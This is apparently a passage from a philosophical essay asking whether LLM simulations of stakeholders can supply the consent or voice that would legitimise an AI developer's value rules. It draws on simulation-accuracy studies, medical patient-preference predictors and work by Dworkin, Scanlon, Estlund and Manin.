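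More encouragingly, where real groups differed by more than five points at the start, the six models got the direction of the difference right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. That is far better than in the first test, probably because these agents' prompts named a party and the earlier ones didn't. Even so, the figures for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. The simulation was also at some disadvantage, since the real panel had three days with experts and moderators and the agents had two short summaries. Leike proposed training the models on recordings of real deliberations, which this test didn't do. His version might do better, but no one has shown that it does.

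### Simulations built on one person's answers

Simulations do better when they start from what a particular person has said. In the best-known example, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the resulting twin 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The twins gave the person's own answer 69% of the time. The participants themselves repeated their answers only 81% of the time two weeks later. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the usually quoted figure of 85%, which measures the twins' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers they got right. On the same scale, twins given only demographic labels reached 71%.

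A revised version of the paper uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but the accuracy of the interview-based twins has hardly changed, at 69.4%, although the newer test leaves out 27 questions that overlapped with the interviews. Adding a person's other survey answers raises accuracy by about three points. The richer data also roughly halves several distortions compared with demographic labels. For example, answers from simulations given only labels varied 70% as much as real people's answers, compared with 87% for the richer simulations. In five experiments, however, the richer simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misdescribe the population, and they say their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. They disclose that three of them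 co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

Twins did much worse in a test with less familiar material. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and compared 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its person's on the response scale, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, models given only demographic labels 0.746, and a model given no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20.

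The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people and for political moderates. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts and found online targeting less intrusive. This bias should worry AI companies in particular, because a developer that consulted such twins about its own product would get answers that were friendlier to technology than the public's.

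The two teams may disagree partly because of the data. Park and colleagues' revision confirms that simulations with only demographic labels resemble a generic model more than the person, and finds that simulations given both interviews and survey answers resemble the person more. It also finds smaller gaps in accuracy by education and income. But its simulations mostly answered questions that researchers have asked and published for decades.

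*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic games, and tests how well models predict the way a group's answers divide. A score of 0 means a model did no better than predicting an equal share for every option, and 100 means a perfect match. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On a yes-or-no question where people split 62 to 38, that would mean missing by roughly seven points. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may score higher. Two of the findings matter for setting AI values whatever current models score. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people are divided, and the models were least accurate for religious and ideological groups.

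### When a small error changes the result

An error rate doesn't say whether a simulation is good enough, because the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose the developer's simulation reads 95% of stakeholders correctly and errs equally often in both directions. If 62% of people really favor the rule, the simulation counts 95% of them as supporters, plus 5% of the 38% who oppose it:

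0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.608

The simulation gives 60.8%, which is close enough for almost any purpose. Errors like these pull every figure towards 50%, but they can't move a figure past 50% as long as the simulation is right more often than wrong.

Now suppose only 48% favor the rule. The simulation never misreads a supporter, but it takes 5% of the opponents for supporters:

0.48 + 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.506

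The second simulation shows 50.6% support for a rule that most people oppose, even though it misclassifies only 2.6% of people and is more accurate than the first. When true support is 48%, misclassifying just under 4% of opponents as supporters is enough to produce a false majority.

There is no reason to expect errors to be symmetric. The twins' bias towards technology is one-sided, and so is the KAIST study's result on abortion. To turn 61% into 97%, a simulation has to misclassify more than nine tenths of the people on the other side. The developer's 62% is 12 points above a tie, a much smaller margin than the 31 points by which the Korean personas were wrong on average.

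Adding personas doesn't reduce the model's bias. With 10,000 independent answers, the usual margin of error is about one point either way, and with a million it is about a tenth of a point, but these margins only measure how precisely the developer knows what the model would answer. Peng and colleagues found that, averaged over their outcomes, the mean answer of all the twins estimated the human mean about as well as a survey of ten people.

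### Why the check needs real people

The simulated answers don't show the direction of their errors, so someone has to compare them with real people's answers. Simpler checks can catch a bad simulation early. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had nine models rate how harmful various claims are, answering as men, as women and as people on average. The average rating should fall between the men's and the women's. For four divisive topics, it did so for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. None of the models passed the full set of checks.

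Failing such a consistency check is a good reason to stop, but passing it would prove little, since answers can be consistent with one another and all wrong. Neumann and colleagues conclude that every new use needs its own validation, and they acknowledge that collecting the human data for it can cost about as much as a traditional survey. That removes much of the saving that made simulation attractive.

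Even a comparison with real people can be too easy to pass. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reexamined GPT-4's predictions for an archive of 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly (0.81) with the real ones, and 58 of 156 predictions were close enough to the human results to pass a standard equivalence test. But in 42 of those 58 cases, a prediction of no effect would also have passed. The human results were so close to zero, and so precisely measured, that a simulation could pass without responding to the experiment. The developer could make the same mistake by testing its personas only on questions where about 60% of the public says yes, because a script that always printed "60%" would pass.

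Passing one accuracy check also doesn't guarantee that a simulation will stay accurate. Park and colleagues note that a commercial model's behavior may change between versions, and they found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 distort the spread of answers differently. In the KAIST study, asking the same personas the same question again changed 5% to 30% of the answers, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. People also change their minds, perhaps because of the assistant itself once half the country is using it.

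New questions are the hardest to check, and questions about AI behavior are often new. When a question is old, the model's training data may include the results. Peng and colleagues saw this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. A good score on old surveys may therefore partly reflect memory.

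Novelty doesn't always make a simulation less accurate. The European study reports errors of 3% to 5% on new questions, both for its own system and for the two Claude models used for comparison. But the developer can't know whether a simulation will be that accurate on its own question. The only way to check simulated answers to a question nobody has asked is to ask real people, and by then the developer has a real survey. In practice, it would have to check a selection of questions and trust that the simulation is similarly accurate on the others, or use a small real sample to correct the simulated results.

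### Supposing the simulation is perfect

Suppose, despite all this, that the developer ends up with a perfect simulation, which gives the answer each stakeholder would give to any question. No opinion poll comes near this standard, since polls reach only a sample and many people don't respond. Granting this accuracy sets aside every objection that a better model would remove.

If the simulation is accurate, a result of 62% approval means that 62% of stakeholders would have approved of the rule. The developer also knows how each group would have divided and what reasons people would have given. Objections about stereotypes or missing minorities no longer apply, and a developer that wants only evidence of what people would say has what it needs.

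The developer still has to say what "if somebody asked" means. In the Shin-Kori panel, 57.0% favored resuming construction before studying the issue and 59.2% did after discussing it, and a perfect simulation would reproduce both figures. The difference is harmless there because the majority is the same. On a closer question, the majority could change between the first answer and the considered one. Somebody would then have to choose which answer counts, and accuracy wouldn't help them choose because both predictions would be correct.

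Perfect accuracy also leaves open whether anyone was asked, could refuse or can object. Suppose Maria is one of the 38% whom the simulation correctly counts against the rule. She doesn't know there was a question, and she had no chance to decline to answer it or to be simulated, even if the simulation correctly predicts that she would have declined. Perhaps she would have said that the question was badly chosen, and that her worry is the assistant discussing abortion with her teenage daughter. The simulation can predict that too, but then the developer only has a prediction in a file. Maria has made no complaint that anybody has to answer or that other people could hear and support, and if an employee deletes the file, she will never find out that she had reason to make one.

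A real opinion poll would have given Maria only part of this. She would have known that someone was asking, and she could have hung up. A perfect simulation is therefore closer to a poll than to a vote. A defender of simulation could also argue that the missing acts would have added nothing, because the simulation already contains whatever Maria would have said. A perfectly accurate simulation does contain the content of her answer. But consenting, speaking up or complaining may have done more for her than give the developer that content.

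## Testing for consent

Maria hasn't agreed to the developer's rule, but she has a complaint only if the developer needed her agreement. People do many things that affect others without asking them. Newspapers don't ask readers to approve their editorial line, and restaurants don't ask neighbors to approve their menus. The objector has to explain why an AI developer is different.

### When a developer needs consent

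In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the most promising explanations. They compare leaving an AI system's values to experts in ethics with letting the affected people decide. Like Gabriel, they start from reasonable disagreement about values. They add that people also disagree about whether there is any truth about values to find, so a developer can't justify its rule simply by proving it correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill it with the political justification that the affected people had a say.

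Without a justification, the developer might be exercising illegitimate authority or illegitimate coercion. People with authority can give others a reason to act by telling them to, as teachers can with their pupils, while people with coercive power can restrict what others are free to do, as the police can. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing problem for AI. A self-driving car with a built-in speed limit drives slower without ordering anyone to slow down. If anybody is coercing the passenger, it is whoever set the limit, even though they act through a machine. An abusive partner who restricts someone's bank account also coerces indirectly.

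An argument from coercion then has to establish four claims:

1. A developer can coerce people through the rules it gives an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. Letting the affected people decide would justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts could not solve the problem.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all of them. Claim 1 depends on what alternatives people have. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, any more than a vegan supermarket does. It might coerce her if it were the only practical or lawful way to shop.

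By this standard, the rule against volunteering moral views coerces hardly anyone. A user who wants a moral view on abortion can ask the assistant for one, or ask a friend. A rule against discussing abortion at all would coerce far more people if every clinic took bookings only through that assistant. A company may therefore need a much stronger justification for some rules than for others.

Coercion may be too narrow a test, though. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) counts AI assistants among the systems that both carry people's messages and shape how they communicate. He lists nudging people and pre-empting their choices, alongside coercion, as ways of governing them. An assistant that added its own verdict to a million letters would coerce nobody, but it could change how a country argues about abortion. Lazar thinks such power can be proper if it serves justified ends,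 follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. That gives stakeholders a claim on the developer, but not obviously a claim to give or refuse consent, since people influence one another all the time without permission.

If everyone is so unsure about values, it is unclear how anyone can be sure that coercion is wrong, which is a puzzle for Claim 2. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the uncertainty may be uneven, so that people can be fairly confident about coercion and much less confident about meat. A rival to Claim 2 is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, a decision rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. The decider multiplies the score that each moral theory gives an option by the theory's plausibility, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the developer is 70% confident in a theory that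 scores its rule at 10 and the opposite rule at 0, and 30% confident in a theory that scores its rule at 0 and the opposite rule at 20. The developer's rule gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the opposite rule gets 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the developer adopts its rule even though nobody outside the company has agreed to it. An objector can attack the decision rule or say that it yields the wrong kind of justification for imposing something on other people.

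On claim 3, Steingrüber and Baum point out that a democratic procedure has normative assumptions, such as equal votes, which some of the affected people might reasonably reject. What they could all accept might also be too little to regulate an AI system. Requiring consent makes this problem worse, because people can have a say in a decision without consenting to the result. If the whole public really voted on the developer's rule and it passed by 62 to 38, Maria would have voted against it and would still not have consented. An objector who demands everyone's consent therefore has to reject the referendum as well as the simulation. It is more reasonable to require consent only where a rule takes something that is the individual's to control, and to base the rest of the objection on voice and accountability.

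### Choosing a product as consent

Claim 4 is doubtful because anyone, including experts, can prevent coercion by keeping several differently aligned systems available. A defender of the developer may go further and say that users consent by choosing the product, since nobody made them open the app and they can leave if they dislike its rules.

Someone who shops at a vegan supermarket hasn't thereby agreed to veganism. The shop doesn't need her agreement to decide what it stocks, because she is free to shop elsewhere. Similarly, using an AI product doesn't show that a user has consented to the values it was given, though consent is mostly unnecessary if users can really go elsewhere.

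*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) cites Hanna Pitkin's criticism of the same mistake in Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. On that view, the government governs people who consent and people who don't the same way, so consent makes no difference. Singh also lists conditions that valid consent should meet: the person communicates it, acts freely, understands the relevant facts and pays attention, and the other party neither dominates nor misleads her. Clicking "accept" usually meets these conditions poorly, because the terms are long and nobody can negotiate them. A user who clicked two years ago may have accepted terms written before the rule existed. If she stays because she believed the announcement that the public chose the rule, the developer has misled her, and her staying is even weaker evidence of consent.

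Exit may also be difficult even when there are many suppliers. Steingrüber and Baum warn against both monopolies and systems that are too uniformly aligned. If five assistants have the same rule on abortion, a user who dislikes that rule can't avoid it by switching between them. This could easily happen if their developers consulted personas generated by similar models. Many people also use an assistant that an employer, a school or a phone manufacturer chose for them.

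The reply doesn't cover non-users. The sister who receives the letter about her abortion never chose the assistant and can't stop using it. It is less clear that anyone needs her consent. In Singh's example, an app posts Alice's photo of herself with friends, and the app plainly needs the friends' agreement because their privacy is at stake. But a letter-writer doesn't need the recipient's permission to get advice about the wording. So the sister probably has no veto over the rule. She has a better claim to a hearing and a remedy if the assistant's behavior harms her.

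### What saying yes changes

When someone does need consent, getting it changes what they may do. In Singh's example, consent distinguishes borrowing from stealing. Opinions don't have this effect. If a neighbor knows that Maria wouldn't mind lending him her car, he has a reason to ask her, but if he drives off before asking, he has still taken it without permission.

Philosophers dispute whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. If it is an act of communication, a simulation plainly doesn't contain any, because Maria has communicated nothing. If it is a state of mind, consent is still missing, even if a perfect simulation shows the developer what is in her mind. Maria has never heard of the rule, so she hasn't made up her mind about it, and the simulation only predicts what she would decide.

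Consent also leaves the person who gives it with some control. Maria could refuse. She could agree on the condition that the assistant doesn't discuss abortion with her daughter, or agree now and withdraw next year. A perfect simulation would predict the condition and even the date of the withdrawal, but the developer could then follow the prediction or ignore it as it pleased. If Maria had the right to consent and used it, her condition would limit the developer whether it liked the condition or not. (An AI delegate that she had appointed and could recall would be a different case, because she would have done something.)

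### Agreement that people would have given

Defenders of simulation can answer that whether people actually consent matters less than whether they would. Ronald Dworkin made the standard argument against this in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls's theory of justice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A court can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday, because he never actually agreed.

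Dworkin thought that talk of hypothetical agreement sometimes had a point. In another of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One suggests abandoning the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. It would make sense to tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the matter before the game. This means that the proposal is so clearly fair that only someone with a winning hand would oppose it. The reason to abandon the hand is that doing so is fair, not that he made any agreement.

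The best contractualist replies accept this and use hypothetical agreement to test whether a rule is fair to each person. Rawls later called his original position, in which people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, a "device of representation", meaning a way to set out which reasons should count in that choice. Simulated stakeholders add very little to this device, because a persona consists of the facts that the veil hides. The parties behind the veil all reason alike, and Rawls noted that one could stand for all. The developer could instead prompt a single model to reason as if behind the veil, but its output would be an argument for readers to judge on its merits, not a finding about the public.

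T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives simulation a larger role. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Applying this to the developer's rule means comparing the strongest complaint any individual has against it with the strongest complaints against the alternatives. A perfect simulation would be good at finding complaints, and might reveal Maria's worry about her daughter when no one on the staff had thought of it.

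The 62% is nearly useless for this purpose. If Maria's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint against an exception for children, the rule as drafted fails even if 99% of people would accept it. The rule may also pass with only 40% support if all its opponents have weak reasons. Scanlon asks what people *could reasonably* reject, whereas a simulation predicts what they *would* reject. Some people, out of habit or deference, accept burdens they have good reason to refuse, and others refuse trivial ones. Someone has to judge how strong each complaint is, and a more accurate simulation doesn't help with that.

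If the rule passed Scanlon's test, the developer could justify it to each person it affects. In Simmons's terms, this would show that the rule is good, but not that the developer has a right to impose it. A contractualist might answer that the right to impose a rule is nothing more than the ability to justify it to everyone. This seems to be the strongest position for a defender of simulation, because it treats consent as unnecessary instead of claiming to have obtained it. Rawls similarly considers political power proper when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. But he applies this test to the constitution, and the constitution he has in mind gives people real votes.

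David Estlund goes further with his idea of normative consent in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In traditional consent theory, people can block someone's authority over them just by refusing it. Estlund thinks that if it would be wrong to refuse, the refusal has no effect, and the authority exists as if the person had consented. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to do as she says so that they can help the injured. The passenger has a duty to accept her direction, so she has authority over him even if he refuses.

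Normative consent would suit the developer because it would cover the 38% too, but a simulation can't establish it. The flight attendant's authority depends on whether the passenger would be wrong to refuse, and predicting his answer can't settle that moral question. The developer would have to show that Maria has a duty to let this company decide how its assistant talks about morality. On the plane, people are badly hurt, the attendant has training, and there is no time to find anyone else. A rule about volunteered opinions can wait a month, and other bodies could decide it. Estlund uses normative consent to support the authority of democratic governments, whose citizens take part in elections.

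### Predicting what a patient would choose

The most detailed debate about acting on predicted choices comes from medical ethics, where doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can't say what they want. Relatives usually decide for these patients, and the accepted standard, substituted judgment, is to choose as the patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged the patient's preference about a third of the time.

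Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, and an algorithm would use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. The simulated public in the running case works in much the same way, with a language model in place of the survey.

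*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines the question of what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that others should carry out that decision. A predictor can answer only the question. Doctors need a separate argument for the moral claim, and they base it on respect for the autonomy the patient had before she fell ill.

Critics object that the predictor doesn't respect this autonomy. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that it treats a person's preferences as if her demographic group fixed them. Stephen John argues that others should decide for a patient only on grounds that she would have used herself. Wendler and other defenders reply that a predictor doesn't need to assume that a trait causes a preference, let alone fixes it. Where someone grew up may help to predict her choice without being her reason for it. Defenders also point out that the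 estimate can supplement what relatives know. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience of deciding for a patient supported the idea. However, a major theme of the interviews was that the surrogates themselves, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, tried to answer the complaint about group data. They propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment, to produce a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could consult. Its predictions would depend on what she had written and chosen, so they could be right even if she was unlike other people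 of her age and background. To the complaint that a machine can't appreciate her reasons, Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said she wanted, he respects her autonomy even if he never understood why.

The evidence that such a system would work is still thin. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2026), a reply to critics, cites a prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is about as good as relatives or slightly better. It also suggests that twins made from interviews might reach "something like 85%", well above most relatives. That figure comes from Park's study and is adjusted for the participants' own inconsistency. The unadjusted figure, 69%, is close to relatives' accuracy, and it was for survey questions rather than treatments.

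More accurate predictions wouldn't settle the disagreement about autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two conceptions of it. One is authenticity, meaning that decisions match the patient's preferences, and a better predictor protects this better. The other is sovereignty, which a predictor does nothing for because it doesn't help the patient learn the facts, weigh them and reach her own decision. According to the survey, relatives who decide for her don't help with this either. The procedural legitimacy objection relies on the sovereignty conception, so anyone who makes it must also accept that if a prediction can't amount to the patient's consent, her husband's best guess can't either.

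Earp and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that their system should predict the treatment that best fits a person's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. They don't want doctors to withhold an intravenous drug merely because the patient would have refused it out of a morbid fear of needles. This makes sense for an unconscious patient. Consent works differently, because a competent adult's refusal counts even when it comes from fear. A developer that corrected its simulated stakeholders for fear or bad reasoning might get a wiser rule, but it would move further from their consent.

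### When people can answer

Earp and colleagues propose their predictor for patients who have lost the capacity to decide and haven't left sufficient instructions. Nobody in this debate suggests using one on a patient who can talk. If a doctor operated on a competent patient after consulting the patient's digital twin instead of the patient, it wouldn't matter how accurate the twin was.

Funer and Hempeler describe an accepted order of priority for making decisions when patients can't. Others should first follow what the patient said beforehand, for instance in an advance directive, which is a written instruction about future treatment. If the patient said nothing, they should follow the patient's presumed preferences, and if there is no basis for presuming any, they should do what is best for the patient. Predictors belong on the second level, and Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for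 ranking them below the patient's own words. The first is that a prediction is weaker evidence. The second is that a patient who writes a directive is making a decision. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom they quote, call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary." A perfect simulation would remove only the first reason.

Most of the people the developer simulated could have answered for themselves. The developer's case differs from the medical one in other ways too. Relatives are supposed to act for the patient, but the developer has its own interests in the rule. A correct prediction about a patient also leads to the treatment she would have chosen, whereas the developer adds up its predictions and applies one rule to everybody. It can correctly predict that Maria opposes the rule and still apply it to her. A closer parallel would be an assistant that predicted whether each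 user wanted volunteered opinions, set itself accordingly, and let her change the setting. Maria would then get what she wanted, though she would consent only once she knew about the setting and chose to keep it. This can't work for every value, because some settings affect people other than the user.

Defenders can point to Leike's millions of small questions and reply that in practice the stakeholders are as hard to reach as an unconscious patient. This reply has some merit, but a doctor who treats an unconscious patient doesn't claim to have her consent. The doctor is justified in acting without it because someone has to decide now and the treatment is for her benefit. Similarly, a developer that can't ask stakeholders about a minor question may decide it alone and say so.

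Some stakeholders can't answer, including people with advanced dementia, young children and everyone not yet born. People with dementia once had views of their own, so a simulation of them could do roughly what Rid and Wendler intended. Babies and future generations have left no choices or statements to predict from, so a simulation of them would amount to a guess about what is good for them.

### Consent to being simulated

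Whether people consented to being simulated is a separate question from whether they consented to the rule, and some would say no. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, argues that people care about how others work out their preferences, sometimes more than about the result. His example is Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and wants her to have no say in his treatment, even though she is the one who knows what he would choose. Mainz cites a study in which roughly 15% of patients preferred that nobody use a predictor on them. Even if the predictor could identify these people and leave them out, it would first have to predict whether they wanted to be predicted, and they might object to that too, which threatens an infinite regress.

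The developer would have the same difficulty. It could learn from a perfect simulation that 85% of people don't mind being simulated, but it would have simulated the other 15% to find this out. To respect their wishes, it has to ask people before simulating them.

How much this matters depends on the simulation. The developer's personas don't copy anyone in particular, so it is hard to say whose permission the developer needed. A digital twin of Maria clearly requires her permission. Earp and colleagues want their predictor to be voluntary whenever possible, and say that patients can exclude sources such as old social media posts. In 2024 they took no position on what to do if a patient had never given permission. In their 2026 reply, they say that doctors should at first use the system only with explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or from someone entitled to decide for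 her. Maria is competent, so no one else can give permission for her twin. Permission to use her interview for research wouldn't cover using it to set an assistant's rules either.

Even full permission for the twin isn't consent to the rule. Maria might agree to be simulated out of curiosity, and the developer might then adopt the rule against her twin's vote. Even if the twin voted for the rule, Maria could still object when she read it. Someone else may like the rule but resent having a twin.

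Maria could, however, sign a stronger agreement, to accept whatever rule the twins choose. This would be actual consent to a procedure, like the arbitration clauses that Singh mentions, in which the parties to a contract give up a jury trial before any dispute arises. Under Singh's conditions, her consent would be valid only if she knew what sort of questions the twins would decide and could refuse without losing access to a service she depends on. The agreement could then bind her even if her twin turned out to be a poor likeness, provided the developer hadn't misled her about its accuracy. It would bind only those who signed, and the sister who gets the letter probably wouldn't be one of them.

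## Testing for voice

Few of the developer's rules need anyone's consent, so Maria may have no right to block the one about volunteered moral views. She could still say that the company should have heard her before deciding. Giving people a voice requires less of a developer than getting their consent. Someone who loses a planning dispute has still had a voice if the committee listened and considered her case.

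Whether a simulation can supply voice depends on what purposes voice serves. Hearing people gives the decision-maker information and recognizes the speakers as equals. It can also change people's views when they listen to one another. A perfect simulation would provide the information, so the dispute is about whether it can also provide recognition and help people form their views.

### Information and recognition

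A perfect simulation would give staff more information than any real hearing. At a public meeting, confident people talk the most, parents of small children stay at home, and some attendees can't explain what bothers them. A perfect simulation would avoid these problems. If staff simulated an open meeting instead of a yes-or-no poll, they would learn, in Maria's own words, that her objection concerns her teenage daughter. But someone has to think of simulating the meeting. The 10,000 personas answered one question about a finished draft, so Maria's daughter would never have come up, however accurate the personas were.

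Recognition is harder to define. Suppose two brothers arrange their mother's funeral without their sister because they know exactly what she would say. They pick the readings she would have picked. She may still be angry, because her brothers considered her wishes without letting her state them herself. Showing her that the readings were right would not address that complaint.

A defender of simulation could answer that brothers owe a sister things that a company doesn't owe a stranger. That seems right, so the developer's duty to hear people, if it has one, must come from its power over them. Lazar and Manuali give a political version of this argument. They say that some people inevitably hold power over others, and that an equal right to contribute to decisions affirms that everyone is still an equal. A simulation gives Maria no such right, even if it gives her preferences the same weight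 as everyone else's. How much this matters presumably depends on the assistant's reach, as it did for premise 1.

### Forming a view

In an essay published in English in 1987, the French political theorist Bernard Manin argued that the source of legitimacy is the process by which people form their wills, "that is, deliberation itself". He was arguing mainly against Rousseau, who thought that a legitimate law expresses a general will that doesn't depend on discussion. Manin replied that people come to politics with incomplete information and unsettled preferences, so they have no fully formed will for a law to express.

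If Manin is right, a perfect record of what everyone thinks today wouldn't be enough to make a rule legitimate. The obvious response is to simulate the deliberation as well, and one of Manin's own remarks seems to support this. In *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, a review of Manin's collected essays, Niesen (2025) reports Manin's suggestion that deliberation produces what voters would have liked to say and do if they had known the contrary evidence earlier. A perfect simulation could predict this for everyone.

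Suppose, though, that only 40% of real people favor the developer's rule today, and that the simulation correctly shows 62% in favor after a thorough discussion. The developer adopts the rule. On the day it takes effect, most people oppose it, and none of them has heard the arguments that would have changed their minds. After a real discussion, 62% would actually hold the view and could defend it to the others. The simulation leaves everybody's opinion where it was, so the more a discussion would have changed people's minds, the further the rule is from what they really think. (With today's models the predicted change would be doubtful anyway, because the simulated opinion shifts in the KAIST study mostly didn't depend on other agents' arguments.)

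However, Manin doesn't require everyone to speak. According to Niesen, his model was the assembly of ancient Athens, where orators argued and the audience listened before voting. The listeners didn't need to discuss the matter even among themselves. Each had to hear attacks on her own position, which gave her the materials to convince herself. Manin valued opposition so much that he wanted people to invent it where it was missing, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed a devil's advocate.

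A language model could still usefully play the devil's advocate, or both orators, without conflicting with Manin's argument, as long as the audience is real and the debate leads to a decision. The developer simulated the audience instead.

Manin also later gave more weight to respect for minorities. In 1987 he justified majority rule by saying that a majority's approval reflects the greater strength of its arguments. He later gave up the idea that deliberation as such leads to majority rule, and stressed that debate forces the majority to hear the other camp explain its reasons. In the running case, the 62% don't know that they won, and no one on Maria's side explained anything to them.

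### Which parts of democracy a model may take over

Lazar and Manuali apply a wider range of democratic values to work that appeared mostly in the year or so after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In these projects, language models summarize public comments, combine opinions into new statements, stand in for individual voters or moderate discussions. Lazar and Manuali judge them by six values. Three matter for their own sake:

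- equality, which an equal right to contribute affirms;
- authorization, through which people control those who act on their behalf;
- participation, which lets people exercise civic virtue and so forms part of a good life.

The other parts of democracy matter for their results. Conciliation lets people with opposed interests live together, transformation brings their views closer through contact, and collective intelligence improves decisions. The recommendation is that models should not take over the parts of democracy that matter for their own sake.

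Lazar and Manuali set aside, for the sake of argument, doubts about how well models that stand in for voters would perform. They grant that such a model could follow a person's views more faithfully than elected politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. The models also extrapolate from preferences that people stated once. A designer could fix that by asking people again, but people would still lose the experience of arguing with someone who disagrees and coming to see the matter from that person's side. Lazar and Manuali think this experience has value even when it leads to the same decision.

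The objection also concerns the people who lose. After a majority vote, the losers understand how the votes produced the result, which gives them some reason to accept it. When a model produces the result, the losers can't inspect how it did so or be sure that nobody interfered. This problem remains even if the model is perfectly accurate, because Maria would have to take the word of the company that wanted the rule.

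How much of this applies to an AI assistant is debatable. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that equality and authorization matter much more for the coercive power of a state than for the conversational norms of chatbots, and they see "little harm" in using models to help people take part in designing chatbots. The argument from civic virtue looks weakest here, since few people are worse off for not being consulted about an assistant's manners. The arguments from equality and conciliation have more force when a widely used assistant answers questions about abortion, because the people whose views lose out have something at stake.

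### Replacing the people in the room

Most proposals to replace human participants come from researchers who want data and don't treat replacement as a political matter. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed such proposals in AI development, psychology, user research and related fields. They began with eight that had attracted attention in journals or on social media, followed citations to and from them, and kept the sources that tried substitution or set out to use it. This left 13 papers and reports and three commercial products. They read the sources independently, noted every stated reason for substitution, and then agreed on categories.

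Ten of the 16 favored substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost. Eight aimed to make data more diverse, and six aimed to protect people from harm, such as having to trick a chatbot into producing vile material. Because the reviewers looked for prominent proposals, these counts don't show how common each opinion is among researchers. One of the 16, Constitutional AI, bears directly on value-setting. In this training method, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges which answers are less harmful, and its judgments replace human feedback on harmfulness.

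Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles from intrinsic ones. The practical obstacles include invented facts, poor coverage of minority opinions, and attitudes that stay fixed after training. For example, a model trained before 2018 would have missed that year's change in privacy concerns among social media users. Better models might remove all of these obstacles. The intrinsic obstacles are conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, which they think better performance cannot resolve.

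They use "understanding" to mean that a researcher interprets a participant's answer by imagining herself in the participant's place. In their illustration, an alien appears in a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, registering a strong preference for one of two websites. The researcher can't conclude anything from this because she has no idea what the click meant to the alien. But this part of the problem doesn't seem intrinsic in the way they claim, because perfect accuracy would solve it. If the alien's clicks always matched those of human participants, a researcher could learn about human preferences from them without knowing what it was like to be the alien.

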